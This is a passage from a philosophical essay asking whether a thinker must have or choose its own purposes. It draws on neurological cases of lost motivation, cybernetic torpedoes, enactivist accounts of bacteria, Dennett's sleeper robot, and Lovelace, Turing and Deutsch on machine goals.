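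*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) retells the case of a woman of 18 or 19 with brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning. Her parents left her under an umbrella on a beach. The shade moved with the sun, but she stayed where she was, although according to *Scientific American* she had felt the heat. Her parents found her several hours later with severe sunburn.

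Both patients knew or felt what was happening to them. Mr. M had even reasoned instrumentally, working out that kicking would save him, but this reasoning had no effect on his legs.

Such patients can do much harder thinking when someone prompts them. They pass intelligence and memory tests as long as the examiner keeps urging them to continue. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reports normal intellectual capacities in all three of its patients. But the effects of prompting soon wear off, and Habib notes that in some cases prompting fails altogether.

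### A patient who recovered his drive

Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a fifteen-day coma, he did not speak or act unless somebody stimulated him. When asked directly, he said his mind was completely empty. The researchers tested him three times, but at four months he had so little initiative that he could complete only some of the tests.

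Three years after the overdose, LD was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly, and he reported more mental activity. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75 per cent since the examination at fifteen months. Most of his cognitive scores had changed much less.

| Test | 4 months | 15 months | 36 months | Average healthy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
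| Reasoning about patterns (Raven's matrices) | not tested | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| Verbal intelligence | not tested | 79 | 84 | 100 |
| General mental state | 16 | 22 | 20 | 28 |
| Digits repeated backwards | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Words recalled without cues | not tested | 15 | 13 | 39 |
| Words produced for a given letter | not tested | 3 | 9 | 16 |

LD's reasoning about patterns was average while he lacked drive, and no better once much of his drive had returned. So he doesn't seem to have needed much drive of his own to solve puzzles that an examiner gave him. The low scores are harder to interpret, because the overdose also damaged his memory and his ability to plan, and these problems persisted.

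The last row of the table complicates matters slightly. The test requires a person to keep producing words for a given letter without further cues, which is about as close as a test like this gets to unprompted thinking. LD's score tripled but stayed low. Because an examiner starts every test, we can't learn much from any of the scores about what went on in his mind when he was alone.

### Borrowed purposes

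These patients seem able to think in the service of purposes that other people supply. The bridge player has to remember which cards have been played, infer who holds the rest, and plan several tricks ahead, but he does this only because somebody got him to play. Bogousslavsky, Regli and colleagues (1991), in *Loss of psychic self-activation with bithalamic infarction*, describe two stroke patients who seemed to have lost the need for any mental activity, but whose inertia lifted when another person repeatedly stimulated them. They write that this need for "constant external programming" made the patients resemble robots, and the patients also resemble computer programs that wait for a prompt.

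But a prompt may not always supply a purpose. The man with the lawnmower had already put his hands on it, so presumably he meant to mow the lawn, and his son only got him moving. Mr. M's daughter gave him no instruction. In both cases the patient may have had a purpose of his own and needed a trigger to act on it.

A hand-grip experiment helps to separate these possibilities. In Schmidt and colleagues' *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), patients with the syndrome did two tasks. In one, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win money by squeezing, and the amount at stake varied. The patients followed the instructions about as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease. Unlike that group, they didn't adjust their grip to the amount they could win, although their skin still reacted to the money. Their effort therefore depended on instructions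 but not on rewards, which fits the idea that they can act on a purpose someone else gives them. But the skin responses suggest that they had registered what the money was worth, and that the damage had stopped this from affecting their effort.

Other patients also seem able to judge what matters. A retired teacher told her doctors that her nephew's death was quite tragic and would once have devastated her, but was no longer such a big deal. A university professor whom Habib observed for more than seven years said that he got up because he had to force himself, did things because he ought to, and ate only "by principle". He comes close to Kant's example of acting from duty, a man who preserves his life without loving it. Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020), in *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, report something similar about adynamia, a more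 general lack of drive after brain injury. People with adynamia often know what they want to do and talk about their plans, but cannot get started.

Some patients may have lost more than this. A retired police officer in Habib's article may have had hardly any purposes left. He showed no sign of any desires, and ate food he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as food he used to like.

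Even he doesn't refute the exercise version, because, like Beth before her operation, he had presumably set himself plenty of ends before he fell ill. He is better evidence against a stricter version, in which a thinker must keep setting ends for as long as it thinks. While he was making no plans, doctors found him well oriented, and he did well on most of their tests.

These cases are a weaker objection to the capacity version, because what the patients most clearly lose is the ability to start things, not to evaluate them. With enough prompting, the professor could perhaps have considered whether a life of research had been worth it, and even changed his mind. None of these studies tested whether patients could do that. A defender would say that someone who can evaluate his ends when another person prompts him still has the capacity, and that the injury keeps him from using it unaided.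 This uses the word "capacity" a little loosely, but no more loosely than she already does when she applies it to a prisoner or a man in a deep sleep.

### Empty minds

The professor could sit silently in front of Habib for as long as Habib let him. When Habib asked what he had been thinking about, the professor always answered that he was thinking of nothing, with no idea and no question in his mind. Many patients say much the same. A defender of the necessity thesis might take this as evidence that a person with no purposes of his own stops thinking until somebody gives him one.

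Even if that is true, it concerns only how thinking starts. The bridge player has plenty of thoughts once the game begins. It is also possible that neither loss causes the other. Laplane suggested that the patients have lost a general system for activating mental life. If so, one injury could remove both their self-started purposes and their self-started thoughts.

People who lose the drive to act don't always lose unprompted thought. *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* (Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues, *Brain*, 2013) compared thirteen patients who had auto-activation deficit with thirteen healthy people. Only six of the patients had a complete mental blank while awake, and one had a partial blank. The other six apparently had none. They may have been milder cases, but they make it harder to argue that people who have lost their drive must stop thinking when nobody prompts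 them.

The study was mainly about dreams. The researchers monitored everyone's sleep for two nights. On the second, they woke people during different stages and asked what they had been dreaming. After waking from REM sleep, the stage best known for vivid dreams, twelve of the thirteen healthy people reported something, compared with four of the patients. Two of those four had blank minds during the day. The patients' dreams were short and contained nothing bizarre or emotional. According to Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013), one patient dreamed of shaving and another of writing, though by day neither did these things unless a caregiver encouraged him.

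Leu-Semenescu and colleagues think that the brainstem produces simple dream images by stimulating the cortex. If they are right, the dreamers' minds became active without anyone giving them a purpose. This counts against the broadest form of the thesis, which is about having any mental states. But dreaming about shaving is very different from reasoning, and the evidence comes from only two people.

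It is also hard to know how empty these patients' minds are. Laplane and Dubois say that the feeling of emptiness is sometimes hard to recognise. A patient who struggles to start anything may also struggle to search his memory, and "nothing" is the easiest answer to give. The dream diaries that researchers asked patients to keep have a similar problem. Live Science's *Blank minds still dream at night* reports that the diaries came back blank, but a patient who never writes unprompted could have dreamed and still recorded nothing.

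Some patients also count compulsively. One couldn't stop counting the ceiling tiles above his bed. LD, who said that his mind was completely empty, also had a mild compulsion to count. Perhaps he meant that he had no thoughts worth mentioning, or he counted at some times and had no thoughts at others.

Psychologists have similar trouble with healthy people, who sometimes say that their minds have gone blank. Andrillon and Demertzi (2025) note in *Where is my mind* that definitions of mind blanking have varied widely. In an early study, the experimenters told participants that it meant not thinking about anything. But people may report this either because they had no thoughts or because they immediately forgot them, and they are not in a good position to tell which.

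### Purposes without movement

People with locked-in syndrome have the opposite problem. Damage to the brainstem, often from a stroke, paralyses almost all their muscles but leaves them awake and able to think. Most can still blink or move their eyes up and down. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby had the syndrome when he wrote *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997). He composed passages in his head and memorised them. Then an assistant repeatedly recited the alphabet, and he blinked his left eyelid when she reached the letter he wanted.

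Mr. M knew he was drowning and could have swum to the surface, but knowing this didn't motivate him to do it. Bauby had plenty of purposes, but his stroke left him very few ways to carry them out. It separated purpose from execution within one man, whereas an employer who hires a clerk divides them between two healthy people.

If Bauby had also lost the use of his eyelid, he might have seemed unconscious. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues found a patient who was apparently in that position. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the case. Five months after a severe brain injury, a 23-year-old woman was in a vegetative state, meaning that she was awake at times but showed no sign of awareness. The researchers put her in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain and asked her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her apartment. Each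 request produced a distinct pattern of brain activity, similar to that of healthy volunteers.

Patients with cognitive motor dissociation do mental tasks on command but make no visible response. Bodien and colleagues looked for the condition in 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres, using brain scans, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, or both (*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024). NewYork-Presbyterian, one of the hospitals involved, reports in *Neurology and Neurosurgery* that patients had to imagine actions such as swimming or opening and closing their hands, over several minutes.

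Of the 241 patients who made no visible response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded in the scanner or the scalp recordings. Earlier studies had found the condition in about 15 to 20 per cent of unresponsive patients, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, and only 43 (38 per cent) passed the same tests. The tests therefore miss many people who understand what the doctor wants, and the true figure for the unresponsive group could be well above 25 per cent. However, the researchers tested the patients who were available, not a random sample, so the proportion might differ elsewhere.

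In 2010, Martin Monti and his colleagues asked a patient questions about his life, and told him to imagine tennis for one answer and walking around for the other. He answered five out of six correctly, including one about his father's name. A sceptic could suggest that the word "tennis" sets off activity in the brain automatically, but that is hard to reconcile with this result, because an automatic reaction to a word wouldn't produce the right answers.

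Arab 48's report *Without Surgery* (2026) describes a more recent study in which Columbia University researchers played electronic tones through headphones to 41 unresponsive patients in intensive care. To speed the tones up, a patient had to try repeatedly to open and close his right hand, and to slow them down he had to stop trying. A computer read the signals from his scalp and adjusted the tones. Thirteen patients managed to do this, which showed that they could carry out a task once a machine replaced the hand movements they could not make.

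These experiments show only that the patients could serve purposes the researchers gave them. But someone who could follow such instructions probably had wishes of her own too, such as for the pain to stop or for her family to visit, and Bauby's book shows how much a paralysed person can want. These patients don't refute any version of the necessity thesis, since they may be able to evaluate their ends as well as anyone. They do show, however, that stillness is poor evidence that somebody has no purposes, and this applies to the professor too.

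### Strawson's Weather Watchers

Bauby and the patients in the scanner could still do something, even if only compose a sentence or imagine a game of tennis. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures that cannot behave in any way and have no disposition to. These Weather Watchers are intelligent, grow rooted to the ground on another planet and take a great interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires, so a Watcher may expect rain in the afternoon and hope for sunshine instead. Strawson used them to argue against the view that having a mind is essentially a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways.

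Many philosophers would say that Strawson has misdescribed his creatures. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. By these definitions, the Watchers have neither beliefs nor desires.

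This objection rests on more than a definition. Suppose a thought of rain occurs to a Watcher. What makes it a wish for rain rather than an expectation of it? With a farmer, we can tell from what he is inclined to do. If he wants rain but doesn't expect any, he turns on the irrigation pump, and if he expects rain, he leaves it off. The Watcher isn't inclined to do anything in either case. If nothing else separates her wishes from her expectations, it is hard to see why we should give them different names.

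But wanting rain might still differ from expecting it in how it responds to evidence and in what the Watcher feels. If the clouds clear, a Watcher who expected rain will stop expecting it, while a Watcher who wanted rain may want it as much as before and feel disappointed. If it does rain, she will be pleased. Neither difference requires her to behave in any way. People also want things they can do nothing about. Aristotle observed that we can wish for a particular athlete to win, or even wish to live for ever, although we cannot choose either. Stalnaker could answer that a sports fan would help his team if he could, but it is less obvious what someone who wishes it hadn't rained on his wedding day is disposed to do.

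This seems a good reply to the objection that a Watcher's desires would be indistinguishable from her beliefs. It doesn't prove that a creature with no disposition to act could have desires or beliefs, and the locked-in patients can't settle whether it could. Bauby would have got up and walked if surgeons had been able to repair his brainstem, so he still had the disposition to act, and Stalnaker can agree that he had desires.

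It is also unclear how much thinking the Watchers can do. If a Watcher wonders whether tomorrow will be wet, she may turn her attention from the clouds to the wind, recall what happened last time, and draw a conclusion. Directing her attention like this looks like a kind of action, and her desire to know the answer guides it. If Strawson allows the Watchers to do this, they are more like the patients in the scanner than he intended. If he doesn't, their thoughts just come and go, like the belief of the half-awake woman who hears rain on the roof. They would still have a mental life, but perhaps they could not work anything out.

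If Weather Watchers are possible, they are a problem even for the ownership version of the thesis, which fits every other case so far. The Watchers hope for things but don't aim at anything, so in the usual sense they have no ends. A defender could widen the definition of an end to include anything a being cares about for its own sake. The ownership version would then be compatible with the Watchers, but it would claim only that a thinker has to care about something. On the same wide definition, a Watcher who came to think that sunshine wasn't worth wanting, and stopped wanting it, would have revised one of her ends. She would have some autonomy of purpose without being able to affect the weather or anything else.

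## Torpedoes, bacteria and robots, and whose purposes they serve

The Weather Watchers hope for sunshine but can do nothing to bring it about. A homing torpedo, by contrast, follows a ship through every turn, but it is hard to believe that it hopes for anything. The ownership version of the necessity thesis says that a thinker must have ends of its own, whether or not it chose them. What this rules out depends on what makes an end a thing's own. The ownership version excludes very little if steering towards a target is enough, and it turns into the exercise version if only a chosen end can be one's own.

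Few people believe that a torpedo or a bacterium thinks, so neither is likely to refute the ownership version. But comparing them helps to show what owning a purpose could mean for something that has never chosen one.

### How a torpedo finds a ship

Some torpedoes carry underwater microphones on both sides of the nose. If a ship's propellers sound louder on the right, the torpedo turns right until the two sides match. Suppose the ship is 20 degrees to the right, and each second the torpedo turns through half the remaining angle. Its error falls to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. If the ship swerves, the error grows and the torpedo turns again. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the error causes a movement that reduces it.

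A torpedo can also overcorrect. If it turns through *k* times its error *e*, the new error is (1 − *k*)*e*. If *k* is 2.5, an error of 20 degrees to the right becomes 30 degrees to the left, then 45 to the right, and the torpedo misses.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, compared this kind of failure with an effect of damage to the cerebellum, which helps control movement. A patient's hand may be steady at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist at Harvard. Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as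 closing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors classified behaviour from the outside, by what goes into an object and what comes out. They called an object's behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Purposeful behaviour is teleological, an old word for goal-directed, if it is guided by how far the object still is from that condition.

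By these definitions, a snake striking at a frog acts purposefully, though too fast to correct its aim. A cat chasing a mouse does something cleverer by running towards where the mouse is going to be. A clock is orderly, but its movement isn't directed towards any final condition. A gun can serve somebody's purpose, but its owner can just as well fire it at random. Rosenblueth and colleagues called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", and concluded that the same broad classes of behaviour apply to machines and living things.

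### Taylor, Jonas and the decoy

Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that these definitions were far too broad. He noted that under them even a motionless object "behaves" if other things move around it. A clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve would reach a definite correlation in time with another event, so its breakdown would be purposeful. Rosenblueth could answer that the clock's behaviour wasn't teleological, because no error signal steered it towards midnight, but it would still count as purposeful under the wider definition.

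Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without bringing in human purposes. During the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw German acoustic torpedoes away. To the German navy, a torpedo that hit a noisemaker had failed, but its microphones and rudder had worked as usual, steering it to the loudest noise in the area. Nothing in the torpedo's behaviour makes the ship, rather than the noisemaker, its goal.

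In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper. They insisted that scientists must be able to recognise a purpose from the act itself, without speculating about the nature of what performs it. This is a reasonable rule for an engineer, who can predict a torpedo's path without deciding whose purpose it serves. But it doesn't help us decide whether the purpose is the torpedo's own, because two objects could move in the same way while only one of them had a purpose of its own.

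In his rejoinder, Taylor proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about. He used "belief" broadly, so a man whose chair collapses counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. The torpedo has neither a belief nor a desire, so on this account it has no purpose. But the account also makes it true by definition that anything with a purpose has a mind, which would settle the bacterium's case without any examination of the bacterium.

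The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas explained the difference without assuming that purposes need beliefs. In an essay he included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the navy's purpose as a hammer serves a carpenter's, and its steering mechanism only makes it more useful. Jonas pointed out that a machine exists whether or not it is running. A torpedo can lie in a rack for years without harm, and doing its job destroys it. An organism has something at stake because it is always using up and replacing the material it consists of, and it would cease to exist if it stopped.

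### What the bacterium has at stake

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo developed Jonas's idea into a more detailed theory. They are enactivists, who explain minds by starting from what organisms do in their surroundings. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A living cell produces itself. Its chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production.
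2. A thing that exists only because of its own activity can fail to keep that activity up. Some conditions help it to continue and others threaten it, so there is a standard of better and worse that doesn't depend on an observer.
3. A cell can also detect whether its conditions are improving or deteriorating, and adjust what it does. Di Paolo calls this adaptivity.
4. Things in the cell's surroundings therefore have a significance for the cell, depending on how they affect its survival.

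In Thompson's (2011) example, bacteria swim towards sugar because sugar "for them is food and more of it is better than less". A sugar molecule is food only when there is a creature whose chemistry can use it.

Thompson considers adaptivity essential because self-production alone is not enough for purposes or norms. A candle flame, for example, sustains itself in a sense, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing to protect itself from a draught. Barandiaran and Moreno add that adaptivity needs a regulatory subsystem that works with some independence from the rest of the organism while remaining part of it.

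*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, finds food by swimming in one direction for about a second, tumbling, and setting off again in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the concentration of certain chemicals with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration has been rising, it tumbles less often, so it spends more time swimming toward the food. This is feedback, though cruder than the torpedo's. So if the bacterium has purposes of its own and the torpedo doesn't, the reason can't be that the bacterium steers better.

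Decoys can fool bacteria as well as torpedoes. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* will gather around some chemicals that it can't use as food. A bacterium that follows one of these chemicals into water without food will starve. It has made a mistake by the standard of its own needs, whereas the torpedo that hit a noisemaker made a mistake only by the navy's standard.

It isn't obvious, though, that starving is bad *for* the bacterium and not just something that happens to it. Maturana and Varela originally said that living things have no purposes and that observers attribute purposes to them. Varela later changed his mind, partly because of Jonas. *Living systems* specifically criticizes enactivist theories that make autopoiesis central, as Varela's later theory does. Nobody disputes the chemistry, so an experiment on bacteria is unlikely to show which of Varela's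 two views was right.

Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines is also less sharp than he made it sound. Some bacteria survive harsh conditions as nearly inactive spores and start growing again years later, so they can stand idle much as a torpedo can. And a male honeybee dies when he mates. If an organism's own ends all come from its need to keep itself going, mating isn't one of his own ends, even though he seems to pursue it at least as eagerly as anything else.

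These objections suggest that staying alive isn't the only source of an organism's purposes. But the bacterium still has a much better claim than the torpedo to purposes of its own.

### Owned ends and chosen ends

The bacterium did not choose to need sugar, and it cannot consider whether staying alive is worthwhile. If the enactivists are right, it still has purposes of its own, so having a purpose is different from choosing one. The difference is easy to overlook in adult humans because they usually do both.

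The word "autonomy" makes it even easier to overlook. Di Paolo and Thompson, in *Enactive Approach*, trace their idea of autonomy to the theory of autopoiesis. Roughly, they call a system autonomous if its processes keep one another going and would run down without one another. A bacterium is autonomous in this sense, and so is the accountant, whether or not the criminal is standing over her. A system can be autonomous in this way without being able to evaluate its final ends. Someone who argues that minds need autonomy because living things maintain themselves, and then concludes that a thinker must be able to choose its purposes, has changed the meaning of "autonomy" between the premise and the conclusion.

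The enactivists' argument therefore doesn't support the capacity version, and it fits that version badly in one respect, since the bacterium can't put aside the need that makes sugar matter to it. A defender of the capacity version could reply that self-maintenance is a primitive form of self-government, which grew into the ability to choose ends as animals became more complicated. That may be how the ability evolved, but if the primitive form is enough to give things significance, she still has to explain why a thinker needs the developed form.

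The argument better supports the ownership version if we add the premise that only a being with something at stake can get things wrong by a standard of its own. A thought must be about something, and it must be able to be wrong. The signal from the torpedo's right-hand microphone means "ship on the right" to the engineers, but the decoy suggests that nothing in the torpedo makes this a better reading than "noise on the right". If the added premise is true, a thinker must have ends of its own.

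The premise is plausible for bacteria, which can be wrong only about their needs, but less plausible for people. The half-awake woman who thinks it is raining is wrong if the noise on the roof is a squirrel, even if the weather makes no difference to her. An enactivist could say that she can have idle beliefs only because her ancestors had urgent ones, but that claim about how belief began wouldn't show that every possible believer must have needs.

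The argument also doesn't show that bacteria think. In *Could All Life Be Sentient*, Thompson defends the view that explaining life and explaining mind require the same concepts, including agency and value, but he distinguishes responding to a stimulus from feeling anything. Tyler Burge likewise counts a paramecium's eating as an action without attributing mental states to the paramecium.

### Dennett's sleeper

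Daniel Dennett thought that people who call a machine's purposes merely derived have overlooked where their own purposes came from. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and can do so only by sleeping for several hundred years in a capsule that needs energy and protection. A capsule fixed in one well-supplied place couldn't get away from danger, so you put it inside a large robot that can move and keep it powered and safe.

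You can't give the robot instructions while you are asleep. It has to compete for energy with robots that other sleepers have built, and make its own plans as conditions change. It may form alliances or begin projects that last a century. Another robot may even persuade it to abandon you for some other cause. If an artefact's purposes always belong to its maker, the purposes behind all of this are yours and not the robot's.

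Dennett then points out that we are in much the same position. Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as survival machines for genes. We get hungry, fear heights and love our children because creatures with these tendencies left more copies of their genes. If the robot's purposes are merely derived because it exists to preserve the sleeper, then ours are too, because we exist to preserve our genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalls being dumbfounded that philosophers had dismissed this as too radical to take seriously, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

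This is a problem for the ownership version. People plainly think, so if our purposes are not our own, a thinker doesn't need purposes of its own. A defender of the ownership version has to say that our purposes are ours despite their origin, and then needs a reason other than origin for denying that the robot's purposes are its own.

The obvious reason is that natural selection isn't a designer. The sleeper wanted something and built the robot to get it, but genes don't want anything. A thing has a derived purpose only because someone made it or uses it for that purpose, and nobody made us for the sake of our genes. Dennett would not accept this, because he thought natural selection has intentions as real as a person's, only harder for us to see because it works so slowly and on such a large scale. He returned to the subject in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), replying to two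 critics who had both raised the relationship between evolution and explanations by purpose.

The rejoinder seems right about genes. There is a reason why a wing has its shape, but nobody had that reason in mind. Similarly, hunger is useful to genes, but the hungry person wants to eat and the genes don't want anything. So the comparison with genes doesn't show that we are thinkers without ends of our own.

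Even if a designer had made us for some purpose, we could still have ends of our own. Petersen's Labradors want to fetch even though breeders gave them that desire. His argument from exact copies also applies to the sleeper's robot. If an identical robot had somehow evolved without a designer, it would be odd if only the evolved one had ends of its own.

Jonas's question seems more useful than the question of origins, because it concerns what the robot has to lose. Dennett's robot must find energy or stop, so it is closer to the bacterium than to the torpedo. But it doesn't make its own parts, and if its batteries ran flat, a mechanic could presumably recharge it ten years later. A robot that constantly rebuilt itself from scrap, and fell apart for good if it stopped, would have much more to lose. Jonas's argument would give that robot ends of its own even though the sleeper had designed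 it for her purposes, so the argument counts against torpedoes having ends of their own, but not against artefacts in general having them.

Even this robot might own only some of its purposes. Its need to rebuild itself could be its own while the task of guarding the sleeper was still only hers. Suppose she dies in the second century and the robot, without detecting it, goes on dragging the capsule away from floods. Having nobody left to serve wouldn't be enough to make the purpose the robot's own, just as timekeeping doesn't become a clock's own purpose when the clock keeps running in an abandoned house.

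Dennett's robot is also an imperfect test of the difference between owning a purpose and choosing one, because another robot can talk it out of its mission, so it seems to have some ability to revise its purposes. A robot that planned just as well but could never abandon the sleeper would be a better example of a being that has purposes it can't choose.

### Machines that don't maintain themselves

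Some enactivists have applied the argument to language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue that a system such as ChatGPT is not an autonomous agent, because its activity doesn't produce or sustain it and it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. They call it a library that talks, which can take part in tasks whose purpose comes from outside it.

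The British neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related argument about consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He thinks the brain's predictions ultimately serve to keep the body alive, and that consciousness may depend on this. If he is right, a language model could talk very well without being conscious. It might still be able to reason, since reasoning may not require feeling.

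Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose instead that two systems with the same informational properties deserve the same description, whether they are made of cells or circuits. They sort systems into three classes. Class I systems respond to their input and remember nothing. Class II systems have a memory but follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, the rules change because of what the system has done, and only these systems can be agents.

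The torpedo seems to belong in Class II, with other feedback control systems, because it never changes its rule for steering. A language model is harder to place. Its rules change a great deal in training but usually stay fixed while people are using it. The proposal conflicts with the enactivists' view because an artificial system could in principle belong to Class III without maintaining itself. The conflict is limited, though, because Kagan and colleagues say only that changing one's own rules is necessary for agency, not that it is sufficient. An enactivist could accept this and add self-maintenance as a further requirement.

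Some programs aim to maximise a reward, while others try to take as wide a variety of paths through their situation as possible. The second kind can perform as well as the first while behaving much more variously. Kagan and colleagues also suggest that it could be said to have greater agency, because its actions come from "internal drivers rather than rigid external goals". But such a program did not choose to explore, just as the bacterium did not choose to need sugar. A programmer gave it that drive, and could have given it a drive to collect points instead.

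## Computer programs given their goals by people

The complaint that a machine has only the aims people give it is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do.

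Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine could follow a calculation but could not anticipate a truth that nobody had worked out. Her claim was about the results a machine can produce. Whether a machine can originate purposes is a separate question, since it might find a new theorem only because somebody told it to look for one.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace's claim that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He didn't expect this to silence critics, and it shouldn't, because even the answer to a long multiplication can surprise the person who sets it. His better reply was to ask whether anyone can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from what they were taught. If a person's ideas can come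 from teaching and still be their own, the same may be true of purposes.

Turing had partly agreed with Lovelace two years earlier, in a 1948 report called *Intelligent Machinery*. He thought that a computer that carries out any instructions exactly has as much discipline as anything could have, but that intelligence also requires something more, which he called initiative. This gives the necessity thesis little support, because his typical example of a problem that takes initiative is to find a number with some given property. The person who sets the problem supplies the goal, and the machine uses initiative to search for the number.

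### Deutsch on explanations and objectives

The physicist David Deutsch asks for more than this. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay of 2019, reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations. His argument, which draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can simply read an explanation off the data. A thinker has to guess, criticise the guess, and guess again.
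2. The right guess may be one that nobody foresaw, so a thinker's search can't rule out any ideas in advance.
3. Objectives are ideas like any others, so a thinker must be able to invent and improve them during the search.

Deutsch's main contrast is with chess programs. He says that every improvement in them since Turing's first design has come from confining the search more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could think about anything a person can, could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent a new game. Deutsch says that a chess program cannot have such ideas, and that this inability is how it manages to play.

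He has since put the point more strongly. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". He was responding to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which a future program solves quantum gravity and can explain why it picked that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

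Deutsch's definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily call thinking. The accountant, for example, explains nothing when she adds a column correctly. If she isn't thinking by his definition, then his claim and the claim that she thinks while serving the criminal use "think" in different senses.

The step from ideas to objectives is also doubtful, because "objective" covers both final ends and the intermediate aims people adopt to reach them. Suppose a doctor wants to know why the patients on one ward keep falling ill. She looks for a germ, then for a poison, and finally suspects the water pipes. Her intermediate aims have changed twice, but she still wants to make the patients well. Deutsch has a good argument that she could not have found the answer if her intermediate aims had been as rigid as a chess program's goal, since a doctor who could look only for germs would never have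 reached the pipes. It doesn't follow that she must also be able to stop caring about the patients.

Deutsch could answer that "these patients don't matter" is an idea like any other, and that a mind closed to it might miss something. But she can consider the idea, and even follow an argument for it, without being able to accept it. An addict can do the same with the idea that his drug is worthless.

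Deutsch's account of prehistory is awkward for him too. He thinks nearly everyone, for hundreds of thousands of years, grew up under oppression so thorough that they became psychologically unable to deviate from tradition. They all had the same aspiration, to avoid the punishments and get the rewards. But he also says people in those societies learned language and complicated crafts, and that nobody can learn these without guessing what other people's actions are for, which is thinking by his own definition. He adds that by adulthood they had "in effect been reduced to AIs", so perhaps he believes the thinking mostly stopped when they grew up. It is hard to believe it stopped altogether in people who still had to track animals and understand their neighbours.

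### The chess player that cannot stop

Deutsch doesn't think anyone can wrong a chess program, or harm Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by giving it humiliating tasks. But he says "setting out to create an AGI that cannot help playing chess" is as wrong as raising a child who could never decide for himself how to live. He adds that anyone made like this would have a moral right to rebel, as any slave would.

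This looks like a contradiction. Deutsch calls the AGI a person, a word he uses for all thinking things, yet it cannot give up one of its ends and so lacks the freedom he says minds require.

One possible reply is that the AGI can't choose whether to pursue chess but can choose its other purposes. Similarly, a man who can't stop washing his hands can still wonder why he does it, hate it, and arrange the rest of his life around it. Deutsch expects some of these AGIs to rebel, which they could do only if they could form some purpose besides chess. On this reading, the case is compatible with the capacity version of the thesis if that version requires only that a thinker be able to choose some of its purposes. But Deutsch would have to relax his claim that the whole space of ideas must be open to an AGI.

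Alternatively, the wrong might be in the act of creation itself. Damaging an embryo so that it never develops a mind might be terrible even though no thinker ever exists to suffer from it. This explanation fits the phrase "setting out to create", but not the right to rebel, which a thing with no thoughts could hardly have.

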